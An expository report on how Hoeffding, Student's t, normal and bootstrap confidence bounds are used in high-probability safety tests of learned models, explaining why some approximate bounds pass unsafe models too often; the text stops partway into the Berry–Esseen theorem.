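# Hoeffding and central-limit-theorem confidence bounds in safety checks on learned models

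## What a high-probability safety check computes

A machine-learning algorithm takes data and returns a model, such as a program that classifies tumours or sets the dose of an insulin pump. Some of these algorithms run a safety test before returning the model. The user names an undesirable outcome and limits how often the model may cause it, or how much of it the model may cause on average. The algorithm then tests the model on data not used to choose it. It returns the model only if it can conclude from those data, at a confidence level the user chose in advance, that the true rate or average is within the limit.

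A finite sample gives only an estimate of how the model behaves on cases outside the sample, and that estimate can be too high or too low. The algorithm therefore computes an upper confidence bound, a number that should be at or above the true value with high probability, and compares it with the limit. There are many methods for computing such a bound. Some need far more data than others, and some produce bounds that hold less often than the stated confidence level.

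The general form of the design comes from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019). They call an algorithm that meets the design's requirement "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

### The requirement and what is random in it

Write D for the data set that the algorithm receives and a for the algorithm, so that a(D) is the model it returns. The user's limit enters through a constraint function g, which assigns a number to every model. The number is above zero exactly when the model's true behaviour breaks the limit. If the limit applies to a rate of harm, g is simply the true rate minus the limit. The user also picks δ (delta), the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit. The requirement is then

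Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This form covers different kinds of harm. One algorithm in the 2019 paper predicts the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. In this case, g is the gap between the average prediction errors for men and women, minus a tolerance of 0.05 grade points. Three standard algorithms left a gap of about 0.3 points on the same data, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a page by the research group behind the paper. Another algorithm adjusts insulin doses, and g measures how much a new dosing rule would increase low blood sugar compared with the existing one. In both cases, the user only has to define the undesirable outcome and doesn't need to know the value of g for any particular model. In practice that value is unknown, because it depends on the true distribution of students or patients.

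The probability in the requirement comes from the randomness of the data set D, the only random quantity. A different sample of students or patients might have led the algorithm to return a different model. Thomas and colleagues explain that if someone drew many complete data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most roughly 100δ% of the runs would return a model that breaks the limit. Once a model exists, it either breaks the limit or it does not, so the probability that this one model is acceptable is 0 or 1, even if no one knows which.

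*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, distinguishes two probabilities. The first is the probability that a given model causes the undesirable outcome, which is a property of the model and does not depend on the data at hand. The second is the probability that the algorithm produces a model for which the first probability is too high.

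In a medical example from the 2019 paper, a neural network classifies tumours, and the user will tolerate a probability of at most 0.1% that it classifies a malignant tumour as benign. If δ is 0.05 and a thousand hospitals each collect their own data from the same population and run the same algorithm, the requirement allows about fifty of them, on average, to end up with a network that exceeds the 0.1% limit. The 0.1% is a rate among patients under one network, while the 5% is a rate among hospitals. The requirement also doesn't limit how far those fifty networks exceed 0.1%, so a network that misses 20% of malignant tumours counts as one failure, just like one that misses 0.2%.

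The same two-level structure appears well outside this line of research. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on control policies, uses ε for the first level and δ for the second: with confidence at least 1 − δ, there is at most an ε probability of a scenario in which the policy violates its safety constraints or earns less than a declared minimum reward.

### The procedure

The algorithm first splits D into two parts, D₁ and D₂. It uses D₁ to choose one model, the candidate model θc. It then runs the safety test, which uses D₂ to compute an upper confidence bound U on g(θc). If U is zero or less, the algorithm returns θc. Otherwise, it returns the message No Solution Found.

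Putting more data in D₁ improves the candidate but leaves less for D₂, which loosens the bound. The 2019 paper's regression algorithms put 20% of the data in D₁ and 80% in D₂. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, which presents the group's teaching code, uses 40% and 60%, describes the choice as arbitrary, and notes that the best division is an open question.

If the algorithm picked the model that performs best on D₁, that model would often fail the safety test and the user would get no solution. UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* therefore restricts the search to models that look likely to pass. For each model, the algorithm estimates what U would be in the safety test, using the scores in D₁ and the number of cases in D₂. These estimates tend to be too optimistic because the search also uses D₁ to choose the model. To compensate, the tutorial doubles the safety margin in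 the estimate, a fix it calls a hack. These adjustments affect how often the algorithm returns No Solution Found, but not the guarantee, which depends only on the safety test and holds for any candidate the first stage supplies.

The guarantee requires that the candidate model be chosen without using D₂. An algorithm that chose and tested a model on the same data would tend to choose models whose faults don't show up in those data. Thomas and colleagues show that if the algorithm could return any model whose bound, computed on one shared data set, was low enough, the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit could be as large as δ times the number of models under consideration. At δ = 0.05, this worst-case probability reaches 1 with twenty models, and a neural network has vastly more possible settings. Testing a single candidate on fresh data brings the probability back down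 to at most δ, provided that nobody tests a second candidate on the same D₂ after the first fails.

No Solution Found can mean that there is too little data for the confidence the user wants, that the candidate does break the limit, or that the user set a limit no model can meet. By convention, g(No Solution Found) is at most zero, so the message counts as acceptable under the requirement. This convention makes sense when there is already something to fall back on, such as the insulin settings a physician chose. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the framework may not be viable when a new decision rule is needed regardless.

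The convention also means, as the paper points out, that an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found meets the requirement perfectly. A bound that never lets a good model through is worthless, however, so the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for algorithms of this design, plots three quantities against the amount of data. The first is the performance of the returned model, such as its accuracy. The second is the "solution rate", the probability that the algorithm returns a model at all. The third is the "failure rate", which concerns unsafe models that pass the safety test, an event called a "false pass" below.

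Recent work on language models has the same structure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), a model answers a question only when its uncertainty score falls below a threshold. For each threshold on a list, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answered questions. It returns "NULL" if no threshold brings the bound below the user's limit.

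### From test cases to a bound

One example illustrates all the bounds. A model is allowed to cause harm in at most 1% of cases, and δ is 0.05, so the check must be right with 95% confidence. A tester runs the candidate model on n cases from the safety data and scores each case 1 if the model caused harm and 0 if it did not.

The *mean* μ of the score is its average over all cases the model could be given, weighted by how often they occur. When scores are 0 or 1, the mean equals the true rate of harm, so here g(θc) = μ − 0.01. The *variance* σ² is the average squared distance of a score from the mean, and its square root σ is the *standard deviation*. A score that equals 1 with probability μ has variance μ(1 − μ), or 0.0099 at a harm rate of 1%. Scores are *independent and identically distributed* when every case comes from the same distribution and the result of one case gives no information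 about the result of another. An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over repeated samples equals the true value.

In a safety test, the last two properties usually follow from how the test works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) makes this argument for a test of language models. The held-out cases are independent of one another, and the tester applies the same fixed scoring function to each, so the scores are independent and share a distribution. Their expected value is, by definition, the quantity the user wants to limit.

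Checking only whether the average of the n scores is at most 1% can give the wrong result, because the average varies from sample to sample. For independent and identically distributed scores with mean μ and variance σ², the sample average has mean μ and variance σ²/n. At a harm rate of 1% and n = 100, its standard deviation is about 0.01, as large as the limit. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 takes 10,000 cases.

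The obvious check can therefore pass unsafe models. A model that causes harm in 2% of cases, twice the limit, gets through 50 test cases without a single harm 36% of the time, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. A larger sample catches that model but can still miss models closer to the limit. If the true rate is 1.1% and the tester runs 1,000 cases, the sample average is still 1% or less about 46% of the time. However large n is, some models slightly over the limit pass almost half the time, so no amount of data lowers the worst-case chance of passing an unsafe model to 5%.

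Thomas and colleagues encountered the problem in a setting closer to ordinary machine learning, where the algorithm subtracts a penalty for undesirable behaviour from its objective. With few data, the algorithm may select a model that shows no discrimination in the sample but a great deal on new cases. A heavier penalty does not help, because it is calculated from the discrimination measured in the sample, which is already zero.

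The safety test therefore adds a margin to the sample average:

U = (sample average) + (margin).

In the example, it returns the candidate only if this sum is at most 0.01. Equivalently, one can subtract 0.01 from every score and compare the bound with zero, as in the procedure above. The margin should shrink as n grows and widen as δ falls. The hard part is determining how wide it must be, and the methods for computing U differ mainly in how they do this.

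The standard for judging a recipe is its *coverage*, the probability over repeated samples that U is at least the true mean μ. To measure it for a known model, one could draw a thousand samples of n cases, compute U from each, and count how often U is at least μ. Like the probability in the requirement, coverage describes the recipe rather than a particular bound of, say, 0.008, which is either above the true rate or below it.

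Coverage depends on the recipe, on n, and on the distribution of the scores, which the tester does not know. A recipe labeled "95%" may cover the mean 99.9% of the time for one model and 70% for another. In this report, a bound is *guaranteed* if its coverage is at least 1 − δ at every sample size and for every distribution in a stated class, such as all distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The coverage of an *approximate* bound approaches 1 − δ as the sample grows, but may fall short of it at the tester's sample size.

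### Why a valid bound is enough

Suppose that the coverage of U is at least 1 − δ. Chittepu and colleagues prove the requirement from this fact in a few steps, which come down to three lines:

1. A false pass means that the algorithm returned the candidate, so U ≤ 0, although the candidate breaks the limit, so g(θc) > 0.
2. Both can be true only if g(θc) > U, that is, if the true value exceeds its upper bound.
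3. A bound with coverage of at least 1 − δ lies below the true value with probability at most δ, so a false pass has probability at most δ.

No Solution Found never counts as a failure, so only false passes can violate the requirement, and the proof is complete. The candidate is random because it depends on D₁. But for any given D₁, the candidate is one fixed model and D₂ is a fresh sample, so the third line holds for every D₁, and therefore also on average over all possible D₁. This argument relies on splitting the data, which is why the split is worth making even though it leaves less data for each step.

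The proof does not depend on how the model works or how the algorithm found it, so a linear formula and a large neural network get the same guarantee from the same number of test scores. Chittepu and colleagues write the proof for the Student's t bound and note that any other valid upper bound can replace it. The guarantee relies on the bound's actual coverage. If a bound labeled 95% covers the mean only 80% of the time, the proof limits false passes to 20%, and a user who asked for 5% cannot tell from the output.

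The guarantee is stronger than it looks for models far over the limit. A false pass requires the bound to be below the true value and also at or below zero. When the true value is far above zero, this takes a very large error, so such models usually pass with probability much lower than δ. Only models just over the limit pass with probability close to δ.

The requirement limits the share of all runs that end in a false pass, but not the share of returned models that are bad. If an algorithm's candidates always break the limit, then with δ = 0.05 it might return No Solution Found in 950 of 1,000 runs and a model in the other 50. It would meet the requirement even though every model it returned was bad. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarises the guarantee by saying that the deployed policy satisfies its constraints with probability at least 1 − δ. That is correct as long as "deployed"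 includes the runs in which the user keeps the old system, and the old system is acceptable. It does not mean that a model that passed the check is safe with 95% probability.

### How many harmless cases

A useful way to compare recipes is by how many test cases are needed before the model passes, if every case turns out harmless. In the running example, this is the smallest n for which a sample of n zeros gives U ≤ 0.01.

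A model can do no better than a sample without any harm, so the smallest harm-free sample that passes the check is the least data with which a user could hope to get a model approved. A clinic with fewer labelled cases will receive No Solution Found however good its model is, so a smaller minimum is better in this respect.

A safety check can also pass harmful models too often. A model with true harm rate μ produces n harmless cases in a row with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ, so if n harmless cases are enough to pass, the model passes with at least that probability. If 50 harmless cases are enough, a model that causes harm in barely more than 1% of cases passes at least 60% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, and the check cannot meet the 5% limit that the user asked for.

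## Hoeffding's inequality as an upper bound on harm

The simplest margin that is wide enough at every sample size comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. The tester has to know one thing in advance: two numbers, a and b, between which every score must lie. For n independent scores from that range, the upper confidence bound is

U = (sample average) + (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

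where ln is the natural logarithm. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, write the bound in this form and class it among those with guaranteed coverage for all distributions on the range from a to b. Thomas and colleagues name the inequality, next to Student's t test, as a standard tool for the safety test.

In the running example each score is 0 or 1, so b − a = 1, and with δ = 0.05 the margin is about 1.224/√n. After 100 harmless cases the sample average is 0 and U is 0.122, so the tester can conclude only that the model causes harm in at most 12.2% of cases, while the user asked for 1%. U falls to 3.9% after 1,000 harmless cases and to 1.22% after 10,000. It reaches 1% at n = 14,979, but only if every case is harmless, since a single harm would raise the average enough to put U above 1%.

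The margin depends only on n, δ and the range, so a clinic can calculate the minimum number of cases it will need before it collects any. When the algorithm searches for a candidate model, it can also calculate the exact margin the safety test will add, so it only has to predict the average.

### Where the margin comes from

Nowak (2014) derives the inequality from elementary facts in the lecture notes *Concentration Inequalities*. The bound fails when the sample average lies more than the margin t below the true mean μ. Let Zᵢ = μ − Xᵢ be the amount by which the i-th score Xᵢ falls short of the mean. Each Zᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of width b − a. A failure means that the sum Z₁ + … + Zₙ exceeds nt, so the proof must limit the probability of this event.

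The first tool is Markov's inequality. Write E[W] for the mean of a quantity W. If W is never negative, then

Pr(W ≥ w) ≤ E[W] / w

for any positive w, because the occasions on which W is at least w already contribute at least w · Pr(W ≥ w) to the mean. The sum of the Zᵢ can be negative, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. It does apply to the exponential of the sum. Pick any number s > 0 and let W be e raised to the power s(Z₁ + … + Zₙ). This W grows with the sum, so the sum reaches nt exactly when W reaches e^(snt), and therefore

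Pr(Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ nt) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[ e^(s(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)) ].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the scores are independent, the mean of that product equals the product of the means:

Pr(Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ nt) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[e^(sZ₁)] · … · E[e^(sZₙ)].

Applying Markov's inequality to the square of the sum instead of its exponential gives Chebyshev's inequality. The resulting limit on the failure probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, while the limit from the exponential shrinks exponentially in n. For a yes-or-no score with no assumption about the variance, getting U down to 1% with Chebyshev's inequality would take 50,000 harmless cases.

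What remains is to control each factor E[e^(sZ)] without knowing the distribution of Z. Hoeffding's lemma does this. If Z has mean zero and lies in an interval of width b − a, then

E[e^(sZ)] ≤ e^(s²(b − a)²/8).

The exponential curve bends upwards, so on the interval it lies on or below the straight line joining its end points. Replacing the curve with the line therefore cannot lower the mean. The mean of a straight-line function of Z depends only on the mean of Z, which is zero. The line therefore gives the same value as the curve would if Z took only the two extreme values, with probabilities that make its mean zero. This two-point distribution is the worst case among all mean-zero distributions on the interval.

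Let φ(u) be the logarithm of the worst-case value, as a function of u = s(b − a). Both φ and its slope are zero at u = 0. Its second derivative has the form ρ(1 − ρ) for some ρ between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1/4. Taylor's theorem then gives φ(u) ≤ u²/8, which is the exponent in the lemma and completes the proof.

With the lemma in place of each factor, the failure probability is at most

exp( −snt + ns²(b − a)²/8 ).

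This holds for every positive s, so one can choose the s that makes it smallest. The exponent is a quadratic in s with its minimum at s = 4t/(b − a)², and at that value the inequality becomes

Pr( μ ≥ (sample average) + t ) ≤ exp( −2nt² / (b − a)² ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Textbooks often state the inequality for errors in both directions, which doubles the right-hand side and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). Nowak uses this form to derive a sample size of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) for an estimate that is accurate to within ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 18,445 cases. An error in a safety test is dangerous only if the test underestimates the harm, so the test can use the one-sided version, which requires 14,979 cases.

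### What the bound assumes

The derivation relies only on the scores' independence, which splits the mean of a product into a product of means, and on their range, which the lemma uses. The scores may therefore have a lopsided distribution, have several peaks or take only two values, and they may each follow a different distribution. Nowak states the inequality for scores that each have their own range, and in that case U bounds the average of their separate means.

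Hoeffding's inequality also has no minimum sample size. A small sample makes the bound looser but no less reliable. In the running example, the upper bound U is 1.22 after one harmless case, which is correct but useless because the rate cannot exceed 1. After two harmless cases, U is 0.87.

The tester has to know the range of the scores before looking at the data. This is easy for a yes-or-no score, which the tester defines as 0 or 1, but it can be restrictive when the score is a cost. Chittepu and colleagues' safety test averages the costs that a trained model assigns to a language model's responses. They offer Hoeffding's inequality as a replacement for the t test, provided that those costs are bounded.

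Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range of possible scores, which the smallest and largest scores in the sample cannot provide. If every sampled case is harmless, both scores are 0, so the apparent range and the margin are also zero. A tester who took the range from the data would therefore approve the model after a single harmless case.

### Why the tester must assume something

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no formula works for costs of any size without requiring a range.

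A very rare and very large harm can dominate the mean without appearing in the sample. Let F be the distribution of harm per case for any model. Suppose harm under a second distribution, G, is drawn from F with probability 1 − ε and equals an enormous value M with small probability ε. If ε is far smaller than 1/n, a sample of n cases from G will almost never include M, so it will look just like a sample from F. The formula uses only the sample, so it returns the same bound whether the true distribution is F or G.

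The mean of G, however, can be arbitrarily large, because nothing limits M. Suppose the costs under F are all zero, ε is one in a million and M is 100,000. The mean of G is then 0.1, ten times the limit if the user allows an average cost of 0.01. A sample of 14,979 cases from G has a 98.5% chance of containing only zeros, so a formula that covers the mean of G with 95% probability must return at least 0.1 on an all-zero sample. If M is a billion, the formula must return at least 1,000 on the same sample. Because M can be increased without limit, the only bound valid for all such distributions is infinity.

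*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) reviews the theorem and its corollaries. The theorem applies to any class of distributions with finite means that includes a distribution for every possible value of the mean and contains all mixtures of its members. If a confidence set covers the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution in such a class, it also covers every other number with at least that probability, whichever distribution produced the data. A safety check that kept false passes to 5% for every possible cost distribution would therefore pass even a perfectly harmless model at most 5% of the time, no more often than if it ignored the data and approved one model in twenty at random.

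Another corollary in Chen's notes implies that any formula that always returns a finite number has zero worst-case coverage over the class. Without the assumption about the range, the tester therefore has no guarantee, however large the sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same theorem to show that a distribution-free confidence interval for a mean cannot have finite length when the values are unbounded.

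Knowing only that the costs have some upper limit doesn't help either. In the example above, G has an upper limit, M, but the tester doesn't know the value of M.

Some confidence bounds for a mean don't require a known range. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) assumes only that the values are non-negative. This is enough for a lower bound on the mean, but not for the upper bound that a safety test needs, because it doesn't rule out rare, enormous harms. In *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026) work with values that have no upper limit. They assume either that large deviations are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of known width (the sub-Gaussian condition) or that certain averages of the values' distance from the mean have a known limit. Both options require the tester to supply a number that the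 sample cannot confirm. When harm is recorded as yes or no, every value is 0 or 1, so the range is known and Hoeffding's assumption is easy to accept.

### Why the bound is so loose

The guarantee allows a false pass with probability up to 5%, but in the running example the actual probability is far lower. A model that causes harm in just over 1% of cases passes at n = 14,979 only if every case is harmless, which has a probability below 0.99¹⁴⁹⁷⁹, or about 4 in 10⁶⁶. The sample is therefore far larger than needed to keep the risk of a false pass under 5%.

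Part of the excess arises because the lemma replaces ρ(1 − ρ) with its maximum of 1/4, which amounts to assuming that the scores have the largest variance their range permits, (b − a)²/4. A yes-or-no score has that variance when the model causes harm in half of all cases. At a harm rate of 1%, the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, so the standard deviation is about five times smaller than the bound assumes. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of n, offsetting a margin five times too wide takes 25 times as much data. Collecting more cases doesn't correct the assumption, because the formula doesn't use the sample variance. Later bounds that use it remove much of this excess.

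The rest of the excess would remain even if the variance were at its maximum. In that case σ = (b − a)/2, and Hoeffding's margin equals σ√(2 ln(1/δ))/√n. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. A margin based on that approximation would be σz/√n, where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. At δ = 0.05, √(2 ln(1/δ)) is 2.45 and z is 1.645. The ratio of their squares is 2.2, so Hoeffding's bound needs 2.2 times as many cases for the same margin. This factor is 2.8 at δ = 0.1 and 1.7 at δ = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as δ shrinks.

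All bounds of this family apply Markov's inequality to an exponential and use only a preset limit on the variance. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada identify the same two kinds of looseness in all of them. The second kind comes from the Markov step. For a normal variable, the exponential method gives an upper bound of 5% on the probability of exceeding the mean by 2.45 standard deviations, while the true probability is 0.7%. The true probability is smaller than the bound by a factor that grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the mean. Talagrand's *The missing factor in Hoeffding's inequalities* (1995) is about this factor. According to Bentkus's *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004), nobody had improved Hoeffding's results before Talagrand inserted such factors.

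The two effects multiply, so at a harm rate of 1%, a normal approximation with the correct standard deviation gives a margin of 0.01 with 268 cases, while Hoeffding's inequality needs about 56 times as many. The comparison somewhat favors the approximation, because its coverage isn't guaranteed. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% causes no harm in 268 cases 6.8% of the time, which already exceeds the 5% error rate the user allows. Austern and Mackey (2022) explain in *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation* that intervals from the central limit theorem have the best possible width in the limit but incorrect coverage at finite sample sizes, while Hoeffding's are valid at any sample size but wider than necessary. A tighter guaranteed bound can therefore recover much of the factor of 56, but not all of that factor is waste.

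### How the required sample grows

If every score is zero, the bound meets a limit L once

n ≥ (b − a)² ln(1/δ) / (2L²).

For a yes-or-no score, this gives the following minimum numbers of harmless cases.

| Limit on the harm rate | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 231 | 346 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 23,026 | 34,539 |
| 0.1% | 1,497,867 | 2,302,586 | 3,453,878 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the required sample by only 2.3, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of δ. Making the limit ten times lower requires a hundred times the data. In the tumour example, where the limit is 0.1%, a hospital would need almost 1.5 million malignant tumours, all classified correctly, so few hospitals, if any, could ever get a network approved on those terms.

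These figures are minimums, and a good model that occasionally does harm needs more test cases. If the model causes harm in 0.5% of the test cases, the margin can be no larger than the remaining 0.5%, which requires 59,915 cases. A model whose true harm rate is 0.5% would pass a test of that size only about half the time, because its sample average would be above 0.5% about as often as below.

The required n is proportional to the square of the range, b − a, and inversely proportional to the square of the limit. If a safety test scores each case as the harm from the new model minus the harm from the model already in use, the scores run from −1 to 1. The width is then 2, and a margin of 0.01 requires 59,915 cases instead of 14,979. A cost that runs from 0 to 10, with a limit of 0.01 on its average, requires 1,497,867. The required n depends on the limit and the range only through their ratio,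 so changing the units of the cost and the limit together does not affect it.

### When the range is wrong

A tester who isn't sure of the range of scores can assume a wider one. The bound stays valid, because scores between 0 and 1 also lie between 0 and 10, but the wider range requires a hundred times as much data for the same margin. Phan and colleagues prove a similar result for a different bound, which holds for any assumed set of possible values that contains the true one and gets no tighter as that set grows. Their bound requires only a known upper end, whereas Hoeffding's requires both ends because it depends on the width of the range.

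Guessing too narrow a range is worse, because the guarantee no longer applies and the tester may not be able to tell from the output. For example, a tester might assume harm scores between 0 and 1 when one case in 50,000 scores 1,000 and the rest score 0. The average score is then 0.02, twice the limit. A sample of 14,979 cases has a 74% chance of containing none of the harmful ones, in which case the model passes. A score outside the assumed range would reveal the error, but the rare scores that most undermine the guarantee are also the least likely to appear in the sample.

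The looseness of the bound offers some protection when the assumed maximum harm is too low. With a limit of 0.01 and 14,979 cases, the false-pass rate exceeds 5% only if a single case can cause more than 50 times the assumed maximum harm. A tester can't count on this protection in general, because it depends on how loose the bound is at low harm rates. If scores are equally likely to be 0 or 2 and the tester assumes a range from 0 to 1, coverage in large samples is about 89% instead of 95%, though the first score of 2 would expose the mistake.

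Some testers may prefer to enforce a range by recording every harm value above b as b. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the average of the recorded values but not the average of the actual ones, which can be much higher if the model occasionally does great damage. Capping the values matters little if the user wants to limit how often something goes wrong. If the user fears one catastrophic case in 50,000, however, the cap removes the harm that the check was supposed to catch.

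## Student's t bound and why it fails in small samples

Hoeffding's bound is loose mainly because it assumes the largest spread that the range of the scores permits. Student's t bound estimates the spread from the sample instead. If n scores have average x̄, the bound is

U = x̄ + t(1−δ, n−1) · s/√n.

Here s is the sample standard deviation, the square root of Σ(Xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1). The multiplier t(1−δ, n−1) is the value that a Student's t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ. William Gosset published the method in 1908 under the pen name "Student".

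Student's t bound doesn't require a known range for the data, and it needs far fewer test cases than Hoeffding's bound. If the limit on the harm rate is 1%, a model that causes harm in 0.5% of test cases needs 59,915 cases to pass Hoeffding's test and about 540 to pass the t test. But the t bound is approximate, and when harm is rare, its coverage at 540 cases is well below 95%.

### What the central limit theorem promises

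The bound rests on the central limit theorem, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, state for the test scores of language models. Suppose that the scores are independent and identically distributed with mean μ and a finite variance σ². As n grows, the distribution of √n(x̄ − μ) then approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², whatever the distribution of the individual scores. The result still holds if the tester divides by the estimate s instead of the unknown σ, so the statistic

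T = (x̄ − μ) / (s/√n)

approaches a standard normal variable.

The upper bound U fails when it is below μ, which happens exactly when T is below −t(1−δ, n−1). If T were standard normal, it would be below −1.645 with probability 5%, so a multiplier of 1.645 would give the promised error rate.

If the scores themselves are normally distributed, the bound is exact for any sample of two or more, because x̄ and s are then independent and T has exactly Student's t distribution. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal, which compensates for the error in s. At δ = 0.05 the multiplier is 6.31 for two cases, 1.83 for ten, 1.70 for thirty and 1.66 for a hundred. Chittepu and colleagues, who use the t bound in their safety test, note that it holds exactly only under normality and defend it as a reasonable approximation for large samples.

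Harm scores are not normally distributed. A normal variable can take any value, while a yes-or-no score takes only two, and a cost usually has a minimum of zero and a long right tail. For such scores, the central limit theorem describes only the limit as the sample grows. It doesn't give a sample size at which the approximation is good enough, and no single size would work for all distributions. If a model causes harm in one case in n, a sample of n cases has about a 37% chance of containing no harm, whether n is 100 or 1,000,000. For a fixed sample size, that chance approaches 100% as harm becomes rarer.

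Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, distinguish pointwise from uniform asymptotic exactness. The usual interval based on the central limit theorem is pointwise exact, meaning that for any fixed distribution, its coverage approaches the stated level as n grows. It is not uniformly exact, which would require coverage close to the stated level for all distributions at once when n is large enough. They also prove that for yes-or-no data, no method can have coverage of at least 1 − δ at every n and also approach 1 − δ uniformly. A guaranteed bound must therefore remain too cautious for some harm rates, however much data the tester collects.

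The requirement is somewhat easier to meet in a safety test, because the bound only has to hold for models whose harm rate exceeds the limit. With the limit fixed at 1%, the relevant harm rates are all above 1%, so the error of the t bound shrinks as n grows. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about ten times as many cases for the same accuracy.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its guarantee relies on "reasonable but false assumptions", and their example is an appeal to the central limit theorem.

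### Normal-quantile and bootstrap versions

Many testers replace the t multiplier with the normal one, so that U = x̄ + 1.645 s/√n at δ = 0.05. For yes-or-no scores they usually estimate the variance as x̄(1 − x̄), which gives the Wald interval, the textbook interval for a proportion. With 100 cases, the normal multiplier is about 1% smaller than Student's, so the two bounds fail on nearly the same samples. At small n the normal bound is worse. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that the Wald interval with 20 cases and a nominal level of 95% has a mean coverage of 85.1%, and that its coverage falls close to zero at extreme rates.

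The bootstrap uses the sample itself in place of a normal curve. Hesterberg (2014) describes the percentile bootstrap in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. The tester draws n scores from the sample with replacement, so some scores appear several times and others not at all, and records their average. The tester repeats this about 10,000 times and takes as the upper bound the value that 95% of the averages do not exceed.

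A second version, the bootstrap t, computes T for every resample, using x̄ as the true mean, and replaces Student's table with the resulting distribution. It adapts to skewed data much better than the percentile method, but both versions draw only on the scores the tester already has. Phan and colleagues list Student's t, the percentile bootstrap and a refinement of it among the bounds known to violate their stated coverage for some distributions.

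### Two harmless cases are enough to pass

In the running example, suppose the tester runs two cases and both are harmless. The scores are 0 and 0, so x̄ = 0 and s = 0. The multiplier is 6.31, its largest possible value at this δ, but it multiplies zero, so the bound is U = 0. This is below 0.01, so the model passes.

Two harmless cases are enough to pass a safety check that uses the t bound, and two is the smallest sample for which the standard deviation s exists. Hoeffding's bound requires 14,979 harmless cases. A model that causes harm in just over 1% of cases passes the t-bound check with two cases 98% of the time, and a model that causes harm in half of all cases passes it one time in four.

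More data helps only slowly. At n = 100, a single harm puts U at 2.7%, so the model passes only if every case is harmless. A model just over the 1% limit passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, although the user asked for at most 5%. The bootstrap doesn't help, because every resample of a hundred zeros is also all zeros and the percentile bound is therefore zero too.

When Bowyer and colleagues computed error bars for several language models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark, some of the intervals based on the central limit theorem had zero width.

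Rejecting every sample with zero spread fixes the failure at n = 2 but not the problem in larger samples. When a sample of n cases contains one harm, x̄ and s/√n both equal 1/n, so U = (1 + t)/n, which falls to 1% at n = 266. At that size the rule would reject a model with no harms in its sample and accept a model with one. A model at the 1% limit produces exactly one harm in 266 cases 19% of the time, so the false-pass rate would still be almost four times the nominal 5%.

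### The mean and the spread err together

The zero-variance sample is an extreme case of a general problem. When harm is rare, or when a few cases account for most of it, a sample can easily contain too few of the bad cases. Its average is then too low, and so is its standard deviation, because the bad cases are the ones far from the average. The margin is therefore narrowest in the samples that underestimate harm the most. Hesterberg concludes that for data with a long right tail, a correct interval must reach many more of these underestimated standard errors to the right.

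With 500 cases and a true harm rate of 1%, a sample contains five harms on average. A sample with five harms has x̄ = 1% and a margin of 0.73 percentage points. With eight, x̄ is 1.6% and the margin is 0.93 points. With only two, x̄ is 0.4% and the margin shrinks to 0.47 points, so U is 0.87% and the model passes. Two or fewer harms occur in 12.3% of samples.

If the tester knew the true standard deviation, the margin would be 0.73 percentage points for every sample. A sample with two harms would then give a bound of 1.13%, and the model would correctly fail. The model would pass only if the sample had at most one harm, which happens 4.0% of the time. In this example, the pass rate exceeds 5% only because the tester estimates the standard deviation from the sample.

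The sample mean x̄ and the sample standard deviation s are independent when the data are normal. Hesterberg points out that they are positively correlated when the data are positively skewed, and that the correlation does not weaken as n grows. For yes-or-no scores, x̄ completely determines s.

When scores are numerical losses rather than yes or no, the same fault is harder to notice because s is rarely zero. Suppose a model's loss is usually uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.01, but is 10 in one case in a thousand. The true average is about 0.015, above the user's limit of 0.01. A sample of 100 cases has a 90% chance of containing none of the large losses. Its average is then near 0.005, with a plausible standard deviation of 0.003 and an upper bound of about 0.0055, so the tester sees no sign of a problem.

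### A worst-case limit on the error

The Berry–Esseen theorem puts a number on the central limit theorem. Let β be the average of |X − μ|³ divided by σ³, a quantity that grows as the distribution becomes more lopsided or its tails become heavier. For every n, the theorem limits how far the true distribution of the standardised mean can be from the normal curve:

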